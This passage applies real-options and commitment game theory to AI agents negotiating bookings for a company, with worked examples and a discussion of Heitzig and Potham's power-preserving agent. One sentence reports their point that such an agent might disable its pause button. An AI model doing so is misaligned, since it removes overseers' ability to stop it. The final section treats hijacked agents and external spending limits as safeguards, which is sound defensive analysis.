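Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, describe a model by Lambrecht and Perraudin in which the first firm to invest takes the whole market and neither knows the other's cost. Let h be the percentage chance that the rival invests during the next 1% rise in value. With the figures above, a firm should invest once the project's value divided by its cost reaches

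(2 + h)/(1 + h).

This ratio is 2 when there is no threat, 1.33 when h is 2, and 1.09 when h is 10. The threat of losing the project can therefore remove most of the value of waiting.

How much option value survives also depends on how firms respond to each other. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg 2024) models two firms that add capacity in steps of any size. If each follows a simple investment rule that ignores how total capacity is divided between them, they compete away the whole gain from investing. If each would respond to extra investment by its rival with more of its own, neither gains by rushing, and both keep some option value.

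A company that wants a hall may not know whether anyone else wants it. *Dynkin ghost games with asymmetry and consolation* (2024) studies this kind of problem, in which each player weighs the benefit of waiting against the risk that a rival, who may not exist, will act first. In the first hall example, waiting a week was worth 30 and signing at once was worth 10. A 40% chance that another customer takes the hall during that week reduces the value of waiting to 18, which is still better than signing. The company should sign at once only if that chance is above two thirds.

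### A working rule

Most deals don't come with a demand curve, but an agent can still make a rough comparison. The following rule is a simplification offered here, not a published result. The agent should commit when

chance of being believed × concession gained > added chance of impasse × surplus lost + option value lost.

Suppose the company values the hall at €600 and expects to pay €560 if its agent stays flexible. A firm commitment would lower the price by €15 if the owner believed it, which has a probability of 80%. It would also add a 5% chance that the talks fail and the company loses its €40 surplus. The expected price cut is 0.8 × 15 = €12 and the expected loss from failed talks is 0.05 × 40 = €2, so committing gains €10 on average before counting the lost flexibility. The agent should therefore commit if the option it gives up is worth €6, but not if it is worth €11. If it might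 have to pay to back down, the average payment also reduces the €10 gain.

In the duopoly, the rival is certain to believe the commitment and there is no impasse, so the rule only requires comparing the commitment value of 200 with an option value of 178 or 278. The results match those from the formulas.

The table shows how wrong each estimate can be before the decision changes, if the option is worth €6 and the other estimates are right.

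| Quantity | Estimate | Committing pays if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being believed | 80% | above 53% |
| Concession gained | €15 | above €10 |
| Added chance of impasse | 5% | below 15% |
| Surplus lost in an impasse | €40 | below €120 |
| Option value lost | €6 | below €10 |

Several small errors can together have the same effect as one large one. If the chance of being believed is really 70%, the concession is €13 and the added chance of impasse is 8%, the left side is 9.1 and the right side is 9.2, so the agent should not commit.

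The estimates also depend on what the agent asks for. If it demands €25 off, the owner may be only 50% likely to believe the commitment, and the added chance of impasse may rise to 20%. The expected concession is €12.50, hardly more than before, but the expected loss from an impasse is €8. With an option worth €6, the agent should commit to the smaller demand.

#### When the counterpart judges by past behavior

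An owner may infer how firm an agent is from its previous deals, so being only just firm enough is risky. In the duopoly where the first firm chooses 60 or 40, its best commitment was to make 60 with probability one half, which earned 1,900 only if the rival knew that probability. A rival that estimates the probability from an odd number of past choices will get a figure below one half in half of all cases, and will then make 40. The first firm's average falls to 1,650, less than the 1,800 it would earn by always making 60.

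*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that in games of this kind the loss persists even after many observations. The firm can avoid most of it by committing more strongly than necessary. If it makes 60 in three quarters of its choices and the rival has seen 25 of them, it earns about 1,848.

#### When the agent's forecast is poor

The agent's forecast of what its principal will need deserves the most suspicion, because a firm that waits can correct a bad forecast and one that has committed cannot. In the duopoly, an agent that overestimates average demand by e commits to (m + e)/2 and earns

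(m² − e²)/8.

When s is 40, committing beats waiting by only 22. An error of 13.3 in either direction, about 11% of average demand, eliminates that advantage.

An overconfident agent also underestimates the option value. If it thinks s is 20 when s is actually 50, it puts the option value at 44 and expects to gain 156 by committing, but committing loses 78. An agent can check for overconfidence by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. An agent with no past forecasts to check should assume the option value is larger than its own estimate.

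### Choices between binding and waiting

An agent seldom has to choose between a complete commitment and none. In the duopoly, some intermediate choices do better than both. The table gives the first firm's average profit for each choice, with m at 120.

| What the first firm does | s = 40 | s = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits and moves with the rival | 1,778 | 1,878 |
| Commits fully before it learns demand | 1,800 | 1,800 |
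| Commits to a minimum and adds to it later | 1,822 | 1,912 |
| Commits fully, with a public right to leave for 50 | 1,931 | 2,053 |
| Learns demand first and still binds itself before the rival chooses | 2,000 | 2,113 |
| Commits to a rule that sets output at half of demand | 2,000 | 2,113 |

#### Learning first and binding last

The firm does best if it learns demand and still commits before the rival chooses. It gives up nothing, because it can choose the right output and the rival still has to adapt. Software agents may be well placed to do this because they can gather information quickly.

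The risk is that the opportunity disappears. Earlier, a discount of €25 for a booking it could not cancel was enough to make the company sign for the large hall at once. If that offer will still be open next week, the company can instead wait to learn whether the overseas staff are coming and sign only if they are, which is worth

½ × (60 + 25) = 42.5,

compared with 35 for signing today. Waiting remains better as long as the chance of losing the hall is below about 18%.

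#### Committing to a minimum

A firm can also commit to part of its output now and add the rest later. When s is 50, it does best to commit to 35 units. If demand is low, it produces only those 35 units, but that is still more than it would have produced without the commitment, and the rival cuts back. If demand is high, it expands to about 57 units, the same as if it had waited.

The 35 units are what a firm moving first would choose if it knew that demand was low. Ruble proves a more general version of this, which he credits to Maggi. If production would be worthwhile even in the worst case, and the firm can add capacity later at little extra cost, it benefits from committing to some capacity early. The best amount is at least what a leader would choose if it knew the worst case would occur. Ruble says a nonrefundable deposit to a supplier can have a similar effect.

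An agent can commit a company to only what it is sure to need. If the company is sure of 60 guests and hopes for 100, the agent can commit to 60 meals and order the rest when the replies are in. This keeps most of the value of both commitment and flexibility if the caterer mainly wants a firm order, but not if the discount depends on the full number.

#### Committing to a range or a rule

Bizzotto and colleagues show that committing to a range, such as a minimum, can be as effective as committing to an exact figure if the range's limit is set at the right point. In the duopoly without uncertainty, a commitment to make at least 60 units works as well as a commitment to make exactly 60, because the first firm is only tempted to make less. A commitment to make at most 60 achieves nothing, since it still lets the firm make less.

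A range of permitted actions with a gap in it can do harm. In one example, a firm can restrict itself either to a middle range of outputs or to everything outside it. If it rules out the middle range, its rival may expect a very small output and expand. The first firm's best reply then lies in the gap, so the small output is the best one it is allowed. To avoid this, the firm may choose the middle range, although its profit there is about a third lower than if it could not commit.

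The company should therefore bind itself on the terms the owner responds to and stay flexible on the ones it is unsure about. If the owner mainly wants a firm sale, the agent could promise to take one of the owner's halls in June and choose the hall and the date later. The promise loses its appeal if the owner has to keep several halls free until the agent chooses.

A rule can also specify what happens in each case. In the table, a contract that sets the firm's output at half of demand does as well as learning demand first. Conditional contracts like this have to depend on something both sides can check, such as a published index or the number of registered guests.

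#### Buying an exit

An exit fee, as in the leveled commitment contracts above, keeps much of both the commitment value and the option value when the agent would pay it only in unusual cases. In the duopoly, the firm can commit to the output that suits high demand and pay 50 to leave that commitment if demand turns out to be low. The rival must see whether the firm has left it before choosing its own output.

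An exit fee low enough to make leaving worthwhile may be too low to convince the owner that the company will stay. In that case, the agent should choose either commitment or flexibility, whichever matters more to the deal, instead of setting a fee in between.

#### Getting approval before the final offer

If the manager has to approve a deal after it is made, the owner can hold something back in case the manager asks for more. The agent can avoid this by showing the manager the exact terms first, then making an offer that becomes binding as soon as the owner accepts it.

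Asking for approval works best when much of the option value comes from the risk that the agent has misunderstood its instructions. Suppose that in the earlier example €8 of the €11 option value comes from that risk, and the manager would catch three quarters of such mistakes. The check then removes €6 of the option value, leaving €5, so under the rule the agent should now commit. Approval helps much less when the uncertainty is about the world, because the manager doesn't know whether the overseas staff will come either. It also takes time, and the owner may not wait.

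### An agent that makes commitments to people

In bargaining, an agent binds its principal to influence a counterpart. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives a reason for an agent to bind itself towards the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham design an AI agent that aims to preserve and increase human power, meaning people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The agent does not try to work out which goal a person actually has.

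For each possible goal, the agent estimates the probability that the person can reach it. It squares these probabilities, adds the squares and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives the person's power in bits. (Squaring is one setting of an adjustable parameter.) A person who is certain to reach whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power, but this falls to −1 bit if they can reach each goal only half the time, because squaring penalizes unreliability.

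In one example, the agent can do task A or task B, and the person wants one of them. The agent can do one immediately, or it can offer two buttons, with or without a binding promise about what each will do.

| What the agent does | Chance of getting A if the person wants A | Chance of getting B if the person wants B | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A at once | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Offers buttons without saying what they do | 50% | 50% | −1 bit |
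| Commits to what each button does, and the person always presses the right one | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Commits, and the person presses the right one 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 0.7 bits |

The agent commits if it expects the person to press the right button more than about 71% of the time. Below that, it prefers to do one of the tasks without asking.

The result depends on how the agent models people. The agent assumes that a person choosing an action expects the worst response it has not ruled out. Without a promise, both buttons therefore look equally useless to the person. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to give the agent a reason to make commitments, and they say it is "not for realism". The agent's willingness to commit is therefore partly built in, and it is weak evidence about agents with other objectives.

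They also prove a more general result. If the agent can commit at the beginning to any definite plan for the rest of the interaction, committing at once to its best plan is optimal. The proof assumes:

- there is only one person;
- the person and the agent both choose perfectly, apart from the person's habits;
- the commitment does not change those habits;
- the agent does not care about commitments for their own sake.

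Such a plan specifies a response to every situation in the agent's model of the world. It is a rule in the sense above, so it gives up no option value if the model is complete. The proof does not cover events the model leaves out, and these are often the reason a principal wants to keep options open. Heitzig and Potham add that an agent could rarely explain a complicated plan in full, so it would have to choose which parts to communicate.

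The same agent may ask for confirmation before it carries out an irreversible order, both to catch mistakes and to let the person keep the choice for longer. In a small model, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and values a result slightly less for each round of delay. With no confirmation, each goal has a value of 0.90, where 1 means certain and immediate success. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.984 and asking twice raises it to 0.988, but asking a third time lowers it to 0.980. The agent therefore commits to acting after two confirmations, although most of the benefit comes from the first.

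These results come from calculations. Heitzig and Potham's only simulation, in which an agent learned to fetch a key and unlock a door for a person, did not involve commitments. They ask independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach. In their own analysis, an agent that considers itself very useful to people might disable its pause button, which is one possible failure.

### Whether agents should ever bind a principal irreversibly

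A principal might reasonably forbid all irreversible commitments. The working rule relies on the agent's own estimates, and an agent that has misread its instructions or followed a hidden command will make wrong estimates without noticing. A commitment then removes the principal's chance to correct the mistake. Because many copies of an agent share the same faults, one error may also recur in thousands of deals. A ban is simple to state and check, and the principal loses only the concessions that the agent would have won by committing.

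Limits on stakes and authority can provide much of the same protection without giving up those concessions. If an agent may commit the company to no more than €600 per booking, a mistaken booking costs at most €600, however bad the agent's reasoning was. Suppose each booking gains the company €4 on average before accounting for such mistakes. The company then comes out ahead as long as fewer than one booking in 150 is a total loss. The principal can estimate the rate of total losses from experience and forbid commitments if it is above that threshold or unknown.

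The agent needs a limit on its total commitments, say €3,000 a week, as well as on each deal, because a hijacked agent could otherwise make a hundred bookings in a minute and lose €60,000. A program outside the language model has to enforce both limits. They should cover terms as well as prices, since a cheap contract can contain an unlimited liability or renew automatically every year. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme already lets an agent draw on an approved budget for actions it can compensate for, and capping the loss extends that idea to some actions it cannot undo.

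An agent can bind its principal even if people can still stop the agent. A company that has put €550 in escrow no longer controls the money but can still switch off the agent. This makes contracts and deposits safer than commitments built into the agent's own behavior, particularly if those built-in commitments would make the agent resist correction.

The reply is weaker where nobody can limit the harm. A spending limit does not limit the harm from disclosing a trade secret, making an irrevocable threat or promising that the company will never deal with a competitor. A human should approve the exact terms of such commitments in advance, or the agent should have no power to make them. The objection also still holds for a principal who can't afford a single loss. A company that makes a thousand bookings a year can treat a lost €600 as a cost of doing business, but a person with €600 in the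 bank would lose all of it.
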